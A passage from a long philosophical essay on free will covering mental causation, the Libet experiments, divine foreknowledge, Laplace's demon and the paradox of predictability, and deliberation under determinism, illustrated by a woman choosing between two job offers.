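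Her intention passes Weslake's test as well, so line 4 is false on either account. N1 brings the intention with it, so nobody could take the intention away and keep N1, even in principle. We therefore can't show that the intention is idle by supposing that the email would still go out without it. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, explains that on the leading theory of causes as things we could intervene on, two variables can appear in the same causal model only if we can set each independently of the other. A person's intention and the brain state that realises it don't meet this requirement, so the theory doesn't treat them as rivals. Weslake concludes that the theory rules out the exclusion principle, but that this exposes a weakness in the theory.

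Critics can accept all this and still deny that it saves free will. One objection is that neuroscientists can group firing patterns too. If they group N1, N2 and N3 as, say, a high average firing rate in some region, that physical state meets both of List and Menzies's conditions as well as the intention does. This is correct, and Andersen's program relied on such averages. List and Menzies therefore can't always conclude that the intention made the difference *and the brain didn't*. But the objection doesn't support line 4. The high firing rate occurs exactly when the intention does, so either they are the same thing or both make a difference, and either way the intention does something.

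The other objection is that Ruth's intention isn't an independent cause, because it affects her fingers only through whichever firing pattern realises it. This is also correct, and it matters to anyone who thinks free will requires a power that the neurons don't supply, since difference-making can't provide one. But line 1 requires only that Ruth's mental states cause what she does, and her intention does so without being independent of her brain.

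The objections do show that difference-making isn't enough for free will. Professor Plum's intention made the difference to whether Ms White died even in the case where neuroscientists had programmed him to reason selfishly, but that won't change the mind of anyone who thinks he wasn't responsible.

Harris's remark about coffee combines the claim that events in the brain caused the decision with the claim that the decision did nothing. The second claim is the distinctive part of epiphenomenalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* defines as the view that physical events cause mental states but mental states have no effects. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If heavy rain causes a flood and the flood ruins a carpet, the flood still caused the damage, even though the rain caused the flood. Anyone who accepts supervenience should expect evidence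 that brain activity causes decisions, and such evidence is not evidence that decisions have no effects.

### Is physics complete?

List and Menzies do not dispute physical completeness, but Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) reject it in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*. They argue that the present physical state of a brain is too indefinite to be sufficient for what happens next.

One argument starts from the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, interpreted to mean that a particle never has an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time. According to this argument, even the large-scale quantities of classical physics, such as a ball's position, lack exact values. Stating an exact value usually takes infinitely many decimal places, and a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. Beyond some decimal place, there would therefore be no fact about what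 the next digit is.

Finally, the missing digits affect what a chaotic system does later. Simulations of three black holes orbiting one another were sensitive to differences smaller than the Planck length, which Potter and colleagues describe as the smallest possible subdivision of space. They think brains are chaotic too. A large molecule in a cell collides with its neighbours about a hundred trillion times a second, and each collision adds to the indefiniteness. So the state of Ruth's brain at nine o'clock, together with the laws, would leave many futures possible.

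Libertarians often suppose that the brain is mostly deterministic and that a random quantum event occasionally tips a decision. Potter and colleagues reject this view because there is little evidence that a single quantum event can generally affect whether a neuron fires. They think indefiniteness is everywhere, and they ask how an organism manages to do what it wants despite it. They answer that the way the organism is organised constrains its parts without changing the laws those parts obey.

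*Beyond Mechanism* (Potter and Mitchell, 2025) explains how this might work in neurons. The strengths of a neuron's connections set criteria for firing, such as how many signals must arrive, from where and in what order. If the connections change, the same signals may no longer make it fire. What Ruth has learned over the years has presumably changed many such connections, so a message from her father affects her brain in ways it would not affect a stranger's.

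Their claim that the uncertainty principle rules out determinism is more controversial than they suggest. Physicists who favour the de Broglie–Bohm theory or the many-worlds interpretation don't accept it, because both are deterministic.

A more serious difficulty is that indefiniteness gives nobody control, as the thousand reruns of Owen's theft showed. Potter and colleagues agree, so they look for control in the organism's organisation. But organisation works just as well without indefiniteness. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees whether the motion of the air molecules is random or determined, and a neuron's criteria would do the same job in a deterministic brain. Potter and colleagues reply that indefiniteness leaves "causal slack" for organisation to take up. Yet they also write that interactions between particles settle what was indefinite "apparently genuinely at random". If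 so, chance takes up the slack and leaves none for organisation. If organisation instead changed the odds that physics gives, the predictions of physics would fail inside brains, as Carroll and Parola pointed out.

*Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) describes a model of deliberation in which several actions are physically open to a person who has enough control to choose one of them. But if that control comes from deliberating about reasons, compatibilists can also accept it, without needing physics to be incomplete.

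### What Libet measured

People who think decisions do nothing often cite an experiment that Benjamin Libet published in 1983. Participants watched a dot going round a clock face and moved a hand whenever they felt like it, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. The recordings, averaged over many movements, show a slow build-up of negative voltage called the readiness potential.

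Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, give Libet's approximate times:

| Event | Time before the movement |
|---|---|
| The readiness potential begins | 500 milliseconds |
| The participant feels the urge to move | 200 milliseconds |

Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary actions before the person is aware of intending them, but he didn't conclude that free will is an illusion. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* explains that he thought a person could still consciously veto the movement before it began.

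Even if the figures are exactly right, the urge could still have caused the movement. The readiness potential might cause the urge, which might then cause the movement, as rain causes a flood that ruins a carpet. The conclusion that the brain had already *decided* also assumes that the start of the readiness potential is the decision.

The figures are also open to doubt because participants reported the urge only after they had moved. Huang and colleagues explain that the movement may make people remember the intention as closer to the movement than it was. *The performance of mind* argues that the participants had already consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, because the experimenters had asked them to, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

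### Noise that crosses a threshold

In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger offers another explanation of the readiness potential. He argues that it reflects ongoing random fluctuations in brain activity, which feed into a process that triggers a movement when it reaches a threshold. The fluctuations are slow, so one high value tends to follow another.

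Averaging can produce a build-up that nothing in particular started. Suppose you recorded the height of the sea each time a wave came over a harbour wall, lined up the recordings at that moment and averaged them. The average would rise smoothly beforehand, because the water has to rise to get over the wall. Researchers find the readiness potential in the same way, by lining up recordings at the moment of movement. If Schurger is right, the decision comes when the activity crosses a threshold, rather than when the readiness potential starts. That would put the decision much closer to the time that Libet's participants reported.

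Evidence for the role of fluctuations is so far only indirect, according to *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*. A rival model, in which activity rises in a straight line at a different speed each time, also fits the shape of the readiness potential and how long people wait before moving.

Schurger's account allows for a conscious decision but doesn't show that the decision has any effect. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* asks what the decision to move *now* contributes if the moment of crossing is random. In Libet's task the answer may be "very little", since participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas Ruth had reasons to prefer one employer.

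### Asking people before they act

Newer experiments interrupt people before they act, so that they don't have to remember an intention afterwards. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On roughly half the trials, a tone told them to stop, and they then said whether they had been preparing to move. When students stopped in time, the readiness potential did not appear before the tone, even if they said they had been preparing. It appeared only when they were so close to moving that they pressed the key anyway. When the researchers counted these late presses as reported preparation, a build-up appeared there too, which may explain why earlier studies linked the readiness potential to awareness. They conclude that the readiness potential doesn't mark the beginning of a conscious intention.

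Huang and colleagues used a more meaningful task, in which 51 participants had a minute at a time to type as many words as they could in a category such as animals. When a tone occasionally sounded between words, participants reported whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which. The results suggest that people have a conscious intention more than a second before they start typing, compared with the fifth of a second Libet found. Activity resembling the readiness potential was also stronger before tones that interrupted an intention. This doesn't fit easily with Gavenas and colleagues' findings.

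The one-second figure is an estimate, because the tone prevented the action the researchers needed to time. The question may also have made people notice an intention sooner than they otherwise would have. Even so, the result makes it harder to argue that awareness always comes too late to matter.

No measurement of timing can show that an intention does nothing. An experimenter would need evidence that the person would have done the same thing without the intention, which the negative condition rules out. None of these experiments tested whether the person would have. The evidence in Ruth's case suggests that her intention did make a difference. If her friend had told her on the phone that the hospital was about to close, she would have formed a different intention, and the email would have gone to the bank.

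## Does the threat need someone who knows the future, such as God or Laplace's demon?

Ruth's decision may have caused her email. But if God knew last week what she would decide, or a demon had calculated it from the particles a century before her birth, her evening of weighing the two offers can seem to have made no difference. Whether this problem remains for readers who believe in neither depends on what God and the demon each add to it.

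### A will that nobody can force

The religious worry is much older than the scientific one, and van Inwagen thinks the term "free will" entered everyday language through theology. Michael Frede, a German historian of ancient philosophy, argued in *A Free Will* (2011) that Plato and Aristotle had no notion of a free will. Aristotle asked whether people act willingly and whether an act is up to them, but did not describe a will that could be free or unfree. Frede found the notion first in the Stoic Epictetus, a former slave who taught around AD 100. Epictetus held that a tyrant could chain his leg, but not even Zeus could overpower his choice.

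Early Christian writers adopted this idea. Origen, a third-century theologian from Alexandria, used it against people who thought that the stars or a person's inborn nature settled how they would live. In the late fourth century, Augustine used it to argue that evil exists in a world made by a good God because creatures misuse their wills. Some scholars credit Augustine with inventing the notion of a free will, but Frede thought Augustine's version was largely the Stoic one.

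If Frede is right, people first claimed to have free will in response to tyrants, gods and hostile powers. That may be one reason a being who knows the future still seems a more natural threat to freedom than a set of equations.

### If God already knew

Christians also believed that God knows everything, including what people are going to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) credits the philosopher Nelson Pike with starting the modern debate about this in 1965. Applied to Ruth, the argument runs:

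1. On Wednesday, God infallibly believed that Ruth would accept the hospital's offer on Thursday.
2. On Thursday, nobody can do anything about what happened on Wednesday.
3. So on Thursday, nobody can do anything about God's having had that belief.
4. Necessarily, if God had that belief, Ruth accepts the offer.
5. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact entails another, nobody can do anything about the other.
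6. So on Thursday, nobody, including Ruth, can do anything about her accepting the offer.
7. Nobody acts freely if she can't do otherwise.
8. So Ruth doesn't accept the offer freely.

"Infallibly" means that God could not have the belief and be mistaken. Without that word, the argument fails at line 4. Ruth's friend also correctly believed on Wednesday that Ruth would pick the hospital, but the friend could have been wrong, so the friend's belief does not entail that Ruth would pick it on Thursday.

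The argument has the same structure as the consequence argument, and line 5 closely resembles the repaired version of van Inwagen's rule Beta. In both arguments, something that nobody can change entails what Ruth does. In the consequence argument, it is the remote past together with the laws of nature, and compatibilists can dispute whether the laws limit what she can do. God's belief entails her act without the laws, so a reply that concerns only the laws, such as the Humean one, doesn't affect this argument.

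### Boethius, Ockham and Augustine

Some philosophers reject line 1 because they think a statement about what someone will freely do tomorrow isn't true yet, so there is nothing for God to know. This view goes back to Aristotle. "Open theists", who believe God takes risks and can be surprised, also deny that God infallibly knows what people will freely do.

Boethius, a sixth-century philosopher, accepted that God knows everything. He held that God is outside time and grasps all of history at once, so God did not have this knowledge on Wednesday. Thomas Aquinas compared this to the centre of a circle, which stands in the same relation to every point on the circumference. On this view, God has no past belief about Ruth that she is unable to change.

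But it isn't clear that Ruth has any more power over what God knows outside time than over what God believed on Wednesday. Van Inwagen adds that a God outside time could still put the knowledge into time, for example on a stone slab. If God inscribed "Ruth will accept the hospital's offer" on a slab on Wednesday, the argument can start from that inscription.

William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English philosopher, rejected line 2, at least as a claim about everything we call past. Suppose Ruth went to Paris in May and never goes again. Then her visit in May was her last, but this fact depends partly on what she does later, and she could make it false by going back. Ockham's followers call this a "soft" fact about the past, and they say God's belief on Wednesday is soft in the same way.

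It is hard to say which facts are soft. In 1967 Marilyn Adams proposed that a fact about the past is soft if it entails something about the future. But if Jack sat down yesterday, then he won't sit down for the first time tomorrow, so by this test even his sitting down yesterday would be soft. And God's holding a belief on Wednesday seems to be as much a fact about Wednesday as an explosion that day would be.

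A related defence holds that God's beliefs about the future depend on what people will do. Origen wrote that "because something is going to take place it is known by God". On this view God believed that Ruth would accept because she was going to, so the belief can't restrict her. The philosopher Patrick Todd tests this idea by imagining that God punishes Owen on Monday for a theft he will commit on Tuesday. The punishment depends on the theft, just as God's belief depends on Ruth's acceptance. Yet on Tuesday it seems too late for anyone to prevent the punishment, and so too late for Owen not to steal.

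David Hunt's *On Augustine's Way Out* (1999) reduces the argument Augustine faced to two premises: whatever God foreknows is necessary, and whatever is necessary is not free. Hunt reads Augustine as rejecting the second. On this view, even if Ruth couldn't do otherwise, God's foreknowledge did nothing to make her accept the offer, and without it she would have accepted for the same reasons. Hunt compares this to Frankfurt's case of Black, who removes Jones's alternatives without influencing what Jones does.

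The replies of Origen and Augustine are the most persuasive, but they don't help against determinism. Both depend on the point that God's belief doesn't cause Ruth to send her email. The state of the world a century before her birth doesn't depend on her email either, but if determinism is true, that state helped produce the email. Someone who finds foreknowledge harmless for this reason could still think that determinism takes away her freedom.

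### Foreseeing and ordaining

Many religious thinkers have held that God does more than foresee what happens. Theological determinists believe that God decides all of it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia they usually argue from God's power rather than his knowledge. Late in life, Augustine wrote that he had tried hard to defend the free decision of the human will, "but the grace of God was victorious". If God ordained Ruth's email, his decision explains hers, and Origen's reply no longer works.

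Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, looked for a position in between. He held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and uses this knowledge to choose which people and situations to create. God might know, for instance, that Ruth would accept the hospital's offer if her friend was at home when Ruth rang, and so make sure that the friend was at home. God would then have arranged for Ruth to choose the hospital without making her choose it.

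A God who plans what people do resembles the neuroscientists who programmed Professor Plum to reason selfishly. The laws of nature resemble them much less, because laws have no aims. If Ruth's father had moved away last year, the same laws might have led her to the bank. A planner who wanted her at the hospital would have found another way to get her there, perhaps by having the bank withdraw its offer. Living under such a planner is therefore somewhat closer to fatalism than living in a deterministic world is.

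Planning also changes who is to blame. If God arranged for Owen to take the patients' money, Owen could fairly ask why God holds it against him. He has no such complaint against the laws of physics, which don't plan what he does or blame him for it.

A compatibilist can use this difference to explain why manipulation excuses people and determinism doesn't. But in one version of Pereboom's example, the machine that manipulates Plum formed by chance, so nobody planned the murder. If Plum is no more responsible in that version than when someone planned it, the planner only makes it easier to notice that causes beyond Plum's control led to the murder.

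### Taking the knower away

Atheists who set the foreknowledge argument aside because they don't believe in a God who knows the future could still ask whether a free person's acts *could* be known infallibly in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia frames the question using "Gud", an invented being who exists in time and is never wrong about anything.

The argument can also be made without anyone's belief, using only the truth of a prediction. It was true on Wednesday that Ruth would accept the hospital's offer on Thursday. Nobody can do anything about what was true on Wednesday, so nobody can do anything about her accepting. This argument is older than the religious one, and Aristotle discussed a version of it about a sea battle. It has few defenders today, because if any fact about the past is soft, the truth of a prediction is. The prediction was true on Wednesday only because of what Ruth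 did on Thursday.

So the argument needs something in the past that entails Ruth's act and that she can do nothing about. A mere truth about the future doesn't seem to be enough, though God's infallible belief may be. The state of the world a century before her birth, together with deterministic laws, is a stronger candidate because it doesn't depend on her act in any obvious way. The state and the laws entail her act whether or not anyone knows about them.

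### Laplace's demon

In an 1814 essay on probability, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the best-known scientific example of a being that knows the future. He imagined an intellect that knows, at a certain moment, all the forces in nature and the position of every item in it. If the intellect could also analyse all this information, a single formula would give it the movements of the largest bodies and the smallest atoms, and "for such an intellect nothing would be uncertain" (quoted in Ismael 2019, *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*). The name "Laplace's demon" came later.

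The table compares the demon with the two kinds of God, and with a deterministic world in which nobody knows the future.

| | What in the past entails Ruth's email? | What brings it about? | Does anyone else intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A God who only foresees | God's belief | Her decision, which nothing need have determined | No |
| A God who ordains everything | God's plan | The plan, through her decision | Yes |
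| Laplace's demon | The state of the world and the laws | The state and the laws, through her decision | No |
| Nobody knows | The state of the world and the laws | The state and the laws, through her decision | No |

The demon makes no difference to any of the answers. It only calculates what already follows from the state of the world and the laws of nature, so an incompatibilist can make the same argument without it.

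Some philosophers ask whether Laplace's demon is possible, hoping that determinism will be less of a threat if it isn't.

### The box with two lights

Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) introduced what philosophers now call the paradox of predictability. Ismael presents it with a box that has a green light and a red light. Someone feeds the box a prediction about which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. A beginner could write a deterministic program that does the same thing, outputting 0 when the input is 1 and 1 when the input is 0.

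Now suppose that a demon living in the same deterministic world has to predict the box's next flash and feed its prediction into the box. It seems the demon must be right, because it knows everything about the world and its laws, but also wrong, because the box always does the opposite of the prediction. Extra time or computing power won't help, because the box doesn't act until it has the prediction.

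Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the problem as two equations. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* what the box does. The demon must make *P* = *A*, but the box is wired so that *A* = not-*P*. Together these give *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution.

An observer outside the universe doesn't have this problem. Suppose the demon says "red" whenever it can't find a correct answer. The outside observer can calculate that the demon will say "red" and that the box will then flash green. The demon can work this out too, but if it feeds "green" into the box, the light will be red. The observer succeeds because its prediction isn't an event in the world and so can't affect the box.

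The box is therefore not evidence against determinism. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox shows only that nobody can correctly predict something while acting to make the prediction false. A person can create the same difficulty by promising to do the opposite of whatever she predicts, then trying to predict whether she will raise her hand.

### Why no part of the world can know the whole

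Ismael thinks this leaves something to explain. If determinism allowed a demon inside the world to have all the information that fixes the future, something would have to go wrong by accident every time the demon met such a box. The demon would miscalculate, or a wire in the box would come loose. Philosophers discuss similar accidents in stories about a time traveller who goes back to kill his own grandfather and always slips on a banana skin at the last moment. It would be strange if an ordinary deterministic world, without time travel, needed accidents like these.

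Ismael answers that nothing inside the world can have all that information. In Newton's physics, a list of past events entails what happens next only if the list is complete. Even if the demon has listed every particle it has found, Newton's laws allow a world that contains everything on the list plus one more body whose gravity is strong enough to disturb the box. To rule that world out, the demon would have to know that nothing else exists, which it could never learn by adding particles to its list.

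Special relativity gives a clearer reason, which is that nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the demon makes its prediction at noon and the box flashes a minute later. A burst of radiation ten million kilometres away at noon would arrive about 33 seconds later, before the flash, and might scramble the circuit. No signal from the burst could have reached the demon by noon, and nothing that has reached it rules out such a burst. So nothing the demon could have learned by noon entails which light will flash.

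Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the demon doesn't need to know the complete state of the world. It could guess that its list is complete and happen to be right. If it then calculated correctly from that state and the correct laws, its prediction should be correct, but the box makes a correct prediction impossible. Dorst also imagines a world like Conway's Game of Life, but with labelled edges, where an inhabitant might travel through the whole world and learn the state of every cell.

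Dorst's own solution relies on the Humean view that laws are summaries of everything that happens, including the demon's failed prediction. A summary that led the demon to a false prediction can't be true, so the rules the demon used weren't the laws. Dorst compares the laws to a melody, which doesn't exist until someone has played the notes. The solution works only on theories of time on which there are no facts yet about the future when the demon makes its prediction.

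The objection shows that ignorance alone doesn't explain the demon's failure. But we may not need a theory of laws to explain why the lucky demon fails. The complete state of the world includes the demon, so a correct calculation has to cover the demon's own announcement. Since no announcement would be correct, either the calculation goes wrong or the demon announces something other than the calculated result.

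Others have argued for limits of a similar kind:

- **Karl Popper** argued in 1950 that no machine can predict all of its own future states, partly by appeal to Gödel's proof that some mathematical questions are undecidable within a given system. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could return an error message when it meets such a question.
- **Donald MacKay**, writing from 1960, held that a prediction of someone's choice is true only if it would still be true after she had heard and believed it, so that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible, because it ignores the effect of hearing the prediction.
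- **David Wolpert**, a physicist, proved in 2008 that no device can correctly answer every question about the universe it is part of, even if that universe is deterministic and the device has unlimited computing power.

### Unpredictable is not the same as free

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, concludes from the paradox that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself, and that this removes the greatest obstacle to free will. But Takács defines scientific determinism to include the possibility of predicting every event from within the world. If the paradox shows that such prediction is impossible, scientific determinism is false by definition. This doesn't affect determinism in the sense that the consequence argument uses.

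The box is the best evidence that unpredictability isn't freedom, because it can defeat any prediction fed into it and yet has no free will. Being predictable doesn't make anyone unfree either. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix the shed tomorrow. If you hear the prediction and see no good reason not to help, you still seem free, because the prediction fits your character and reasons.

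Rummens and Cuypers think people have a worthwhile kind of control, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control". If a friend tells Ruth that she will obviously choose the hospital, she can treat the remark as one more thing to consider, and even choose the bank to prove the friend wrong. She can have this control in a deterministic world. It is a special case of the ability to respond to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza describe, and it would be just as real if nobody shared their predictions.

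Ismael mostly avoids drawing conclusions about free will but makes a stronger claim about decisions. Even in a deterministic world, Ismael says, nothing in Ruth's causal past settled her decision until she made it. Between nine and ten o'clock on Thursday, influences reached her kitchen that could not have reached it before nine, so nothing that could have affected her by nine entails what she did at ten.

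This corrects a common picture of determinism, on which everything that has already happened to Ruth pushes her towards one outcome, but it doesn't give her the ability to do otherwise that incompatibilists want. If physics is deterministic in the way Ismael describes, the email is entailed by the laws together with all the events, a century before Ruth's birth, whose influence could have reached the kitchen by ten o'clock on Thursday. Some of these events happened so far away that no signal from them had arrived by nine, and Ismael holds that at nine they were no more settled than Ruth's decision. But Ruth could do nothing about them either. An incompatibilist can restate the consequence argument with all these events as the remote past, and the argument doesn't require a demon who knows about them.

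### What people say about perfect predictors

Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner described a version of the demon to students in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006). In their story, twenty years before Jeremy is born, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature and the current state of the world that he will rob a bank at a particular time. Its predictions are always correct, and Jeremy robs the bank. About 76 per cent of the students said he did so of his own free will.

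Nichols and Knobe's Universe A, by contrast, contains no predictor, yet most of their students denied that anyone there could be fully morally responsible. The two studies asked different questions, but their results give no sign that a predictor is what makes determinism seem threatening.

The neuroscientist Sam Harris has used an imagined perfect brain scanner to argue that free will is an illusion. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, tested how students respond to a story about such a scanner. A woman named Jill wears it for a month, and neuroscientists use it to predict her every decision before she is aware of making it. They can't alter her brain activity. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. Of the 122 students whose answers counted, 91 per cent agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own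 free will, and only 12 per cent agreed that people would lack free will if this technology existed.

The neuroscientists in the story don't tell Jill their predictions. If they had to, and she was determined to prove them wrong, they could not be right every time, for the same reason that the demon can't be right about the box.

Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), concluded that most people don't see perfect prediction from the brain as a threat to free will unless it also makes them worry about manipulation. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols, in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics* (2015), repeated part of that study with the same stories and analysed answers from 102 people. When neuroscientists in the story only predicted Jill's vote, 94 per cent said she chose freely, but everyone said she didn't when the neuroscientists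 manipulated her into voting for another candidate.

This is the difference between a God who foresees and a God who ordains. People seem to object to someone else controlling Jill's choice, not to someone knowing about it. Nahmias (2015), in *Scientific American*, likewise denies that brain activity before a conscious decision makes anyone a "biochemical puppet". Neuroscientists who only predict Jill's vote don't control her as a puppeteer controls a puppet.

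But the people who called her free may not have accepted that her vote was determined. Of those who said that she chose freely, 69 per cent also said that she could have voted for someone else *after* the brain activity from which the neuroscientists predicted her vote, and 84 per cent said that she could have changed her mind when she became aware of what she was going to do. Rose and colleagues conclude that people fill in the story with their own belief that choices are undetermined, even where the story contradicts it.

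These answers alone don't prove that people imagine Jill's choice as undetermined, because many compatibilists would also say that she could have voted for someone else, meaning that she would have if she had chosen to. But Rose and colleagues also asked people, in an adapted version of the story, to imagine rolling time back and letting events unfold again, and they report that people's answers also fit an undetermined choice. A compatibilist can't explain that in the same way, because in a deterministic world the same past always leads to the same vote. So people who say that a perfectly predictable Jill is free may be imagining that her brain could have gone either way and that the neuroscientist somehow always knows which way it will go.

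## How can you deliberate about a choice that is already settled?

If Jill had believed that her brain could go only one way, would there have been any point in her thinking about how to vote? An ancient puzzle, the idle argument, seems to show that there wouldn't. Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC), applies it to a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
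2. If it is your fate not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works without the word "fate", as long as "you will recover" has been true, or false, from all eternity.

The Stoic Chrysippus, who believed that everything is fated, answered that some events are fated only in combination with others. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must sleep with a woman, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. Likewise, a patient who is fated to recover with a doctor's help is also fated to call the doctor.

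The mistake is in the words "whether or not". Line 1 is true if it means that someone who is going to recover is going to recover. But line 4 follows only if line 1 means that she would recover even without calling, which is false if only antibiotics can save her. If the past determined her recovery, it did so by way of the phone call. A patient who accepts the idle argument and doesn't call may die.

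Chrysippus showed that deliberating can make a difference to what happens, but he didn't show how anyone can weigh two options while believing that the past has already ruled one out.

### What a deliberator has to believe

*Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* cites Dana Nelkin's observation that philosophers on all sides think deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom. They disagree about what kind. Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet argued in 1966 that it is the libertarian kind. According to Taylor, a person can deliberate only if she believes her choice is up to her, and she can't believe that if she supposes that earlier conditions beyond her control will produce it. As Levy explains in *Determinist deliberations*, van Inwagen and others therefore charge determinists with inconsistency. They argue that determinists reveal a belief that their choices are not determined whenever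 they deliberate, for example between two jobs.

Daniel Dennett and Tomis Kapitan replied in the 1980s that deliberation requires only epistemic openness, meaning that the options are open as far as the person knows. On Thursday evening Ruth doesn't know which offer she will accept, and neither choice conflicts with anything she regards as settled. She can deliberate even if she is certain that the past rules out one of the choices, as long as she doesn't know which.

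Ignorance alone isn't enough, though. Van Inwagen imagines you in a room with two doors. You believe that one is locked and the other unlocked, but you have no idea which. You can deliberate about which handle to try first, but not about which door to leave by, even though as far as you know you might leave by either.

Pereboom therefore adds an efficacy condition. For each option, you must believe that if your deliberation led you to judge it best, you would normally do it for that reason. You can't believe this about the doors, because judging the left one best won't unlock it. Ruth can believe it about the jobs, even as a determinist, because she would write to the bank if she judged its offer best.

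David Widerker, in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019), objects that this still doesn't explain why deliberation is irrational in some cases but rational in those Pereboom accepts. To see the difficulty, suppose Ruth learns that a chip in her brain will stop her from ever judging one of the offers best, but she doesn't learn which one. She doesn't know what she will do, and she would accept whichever offer she judged best, so she seems to meet both conditions. Some people will say that she no longer has anything to deliberate about, and if they are right, the two conditions are too weak.

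But it is at least as natural to say that Ruth should carry on deliberating. Knowing about the chip doesn't help her find out which job is better, and she still has to accept one of them. Determinism is also less of an obstacle than the chip, because the chip blocks an offer however good it is, whereas under determinism the past determines her choice through her reasons.

Epistemic openness doesn't show that Ruth is free. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, accounts of this kind can explain why people seem free when they deliberate, if they aren't free, and may describe what their freedom consists in, if they are.

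### The odds on your own choice

If Ruth can't be certain what she will do, can she at least think one choice more likely than the other? The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that for someone deciding what to do, only her own present action is ultimately contingent. Isaac Levi turned this into the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi defends the weaker version in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, which is that you must treat every option as a serious possibility while you are choosing. On the stronger version, you can't give your options probabilities at all.

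Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* examines Levi and Wolfgang Spohn's betting argument for the stronger version. The argument assumes that your probability for an event is tied to the odds at which you would bet on it. Suppose a friend offers Ruth a ticket that pays £100 if she accepts the hospital's offer. If she prefers the hospital job, she should be willing to pay almost £100, since she can make sure that she wins. If she would need £5,000 to give up the bank job, the ticket is worth nothing to her. Either way, the price she would pay reflects how much she wants the hospital job, not how likely she is to take it.

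The example shows that betting is a bad way to measure this probability, but the probability may still exist. A thermometer hot enough to warm the water it is dipped in gives a false reading, but the water still has a temperature. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for such probabilities. Ruth, for instance, might use hers on Wednesday to decide whether to book a viewing of a flat near the bank.

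The philosopher James Joyce accepts that people can have probabilities for their own acts but denies that these have to match the evidence they had beforehand. Suppose Ruth has put her father first in nine of her last ten big decisions. An outsider who knew only this might reasonably think she is about 90 per cent likely to choose the hospital. Ruth need not agree, because if she decides to write to the bank, that decision is excellent evidence that she will. Critics answer that this concedes most of Ramsey's point, since a probability that you can change by making up your mind isn't much like a prediction.

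On either view, Ruth can learn a lot about her habits and the physics of her brain and still deliberate. She would stop only if she became certain what she was about to do, and people who are certain of that have usually already decided.

### "Could" as a step in a procedure

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, argued in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, that a deterministic universe has room for choices and that people are machines that make them. A choice machine works out what each of several actions would lead to, then does the one with the best result. A machine that only follows rules such as "if it is hot, turn off the heating" doesn't choose in this sense.

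Suppose Ruth's brain follows this procedure. It first labels the actions she can begin tonight, which include writing to the hospital and writing to the bank, as "reachable". It gives the same label to anything that a reachable action would lead to. The job at the bank gets the label, but a place in the England football team doesn't, because nothing she can do tonight leads there. The procedure then scores the results. The bank job gets 12 points for salary. The hospital job gets 10 for salary and 4 for being near her father. The procedure picks the hospital, by 14 to 12.

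If the procedure is deterministic, it was always going to pick the hospital, but it had to label the bank job "reachable" to find out that the hospital was better. On the algorithmic reading, "Ruth could have accepted the bank's offer" means that the procedure gave the bank job this label, which can be true even if it was physically impossible that she would accept. This also explains why her options seem open to her while she deliberates, since the bank job keeps the label until the comparison is over.

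One objection is that this describes search, not freedom. A program that plans car journeys labels roads as reachable and compares them, and nobody thinks it has free will. Someone who accepts the algorithmic reading can agree, because that reading explains only what "could" means. Free will, or responsibility, may also require an understanding of moral reasons.

The label can also be wrong. Danielle can't bring herself to want to touch a blond dog, but she doesn't know this about herself, so she will label the blond puppy as reachable although she can't pick it up. To exclude her case, we have to add that the procedure would have selected the option if there had been good enough reasons for it. This requirement is much the same as the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza describe, so we need a theory of control as well as the label.

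The procedure also has to work out what *would* happen if it selected the action it isn't going to select. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, raises this problem for a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. Only one action is consistent with the program's code, so it is unclear what it means to suppose that the program does something else. Philosophers who study human choice face a similar difficulty, which causes problems in decision theory.

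### Newcomb's problem

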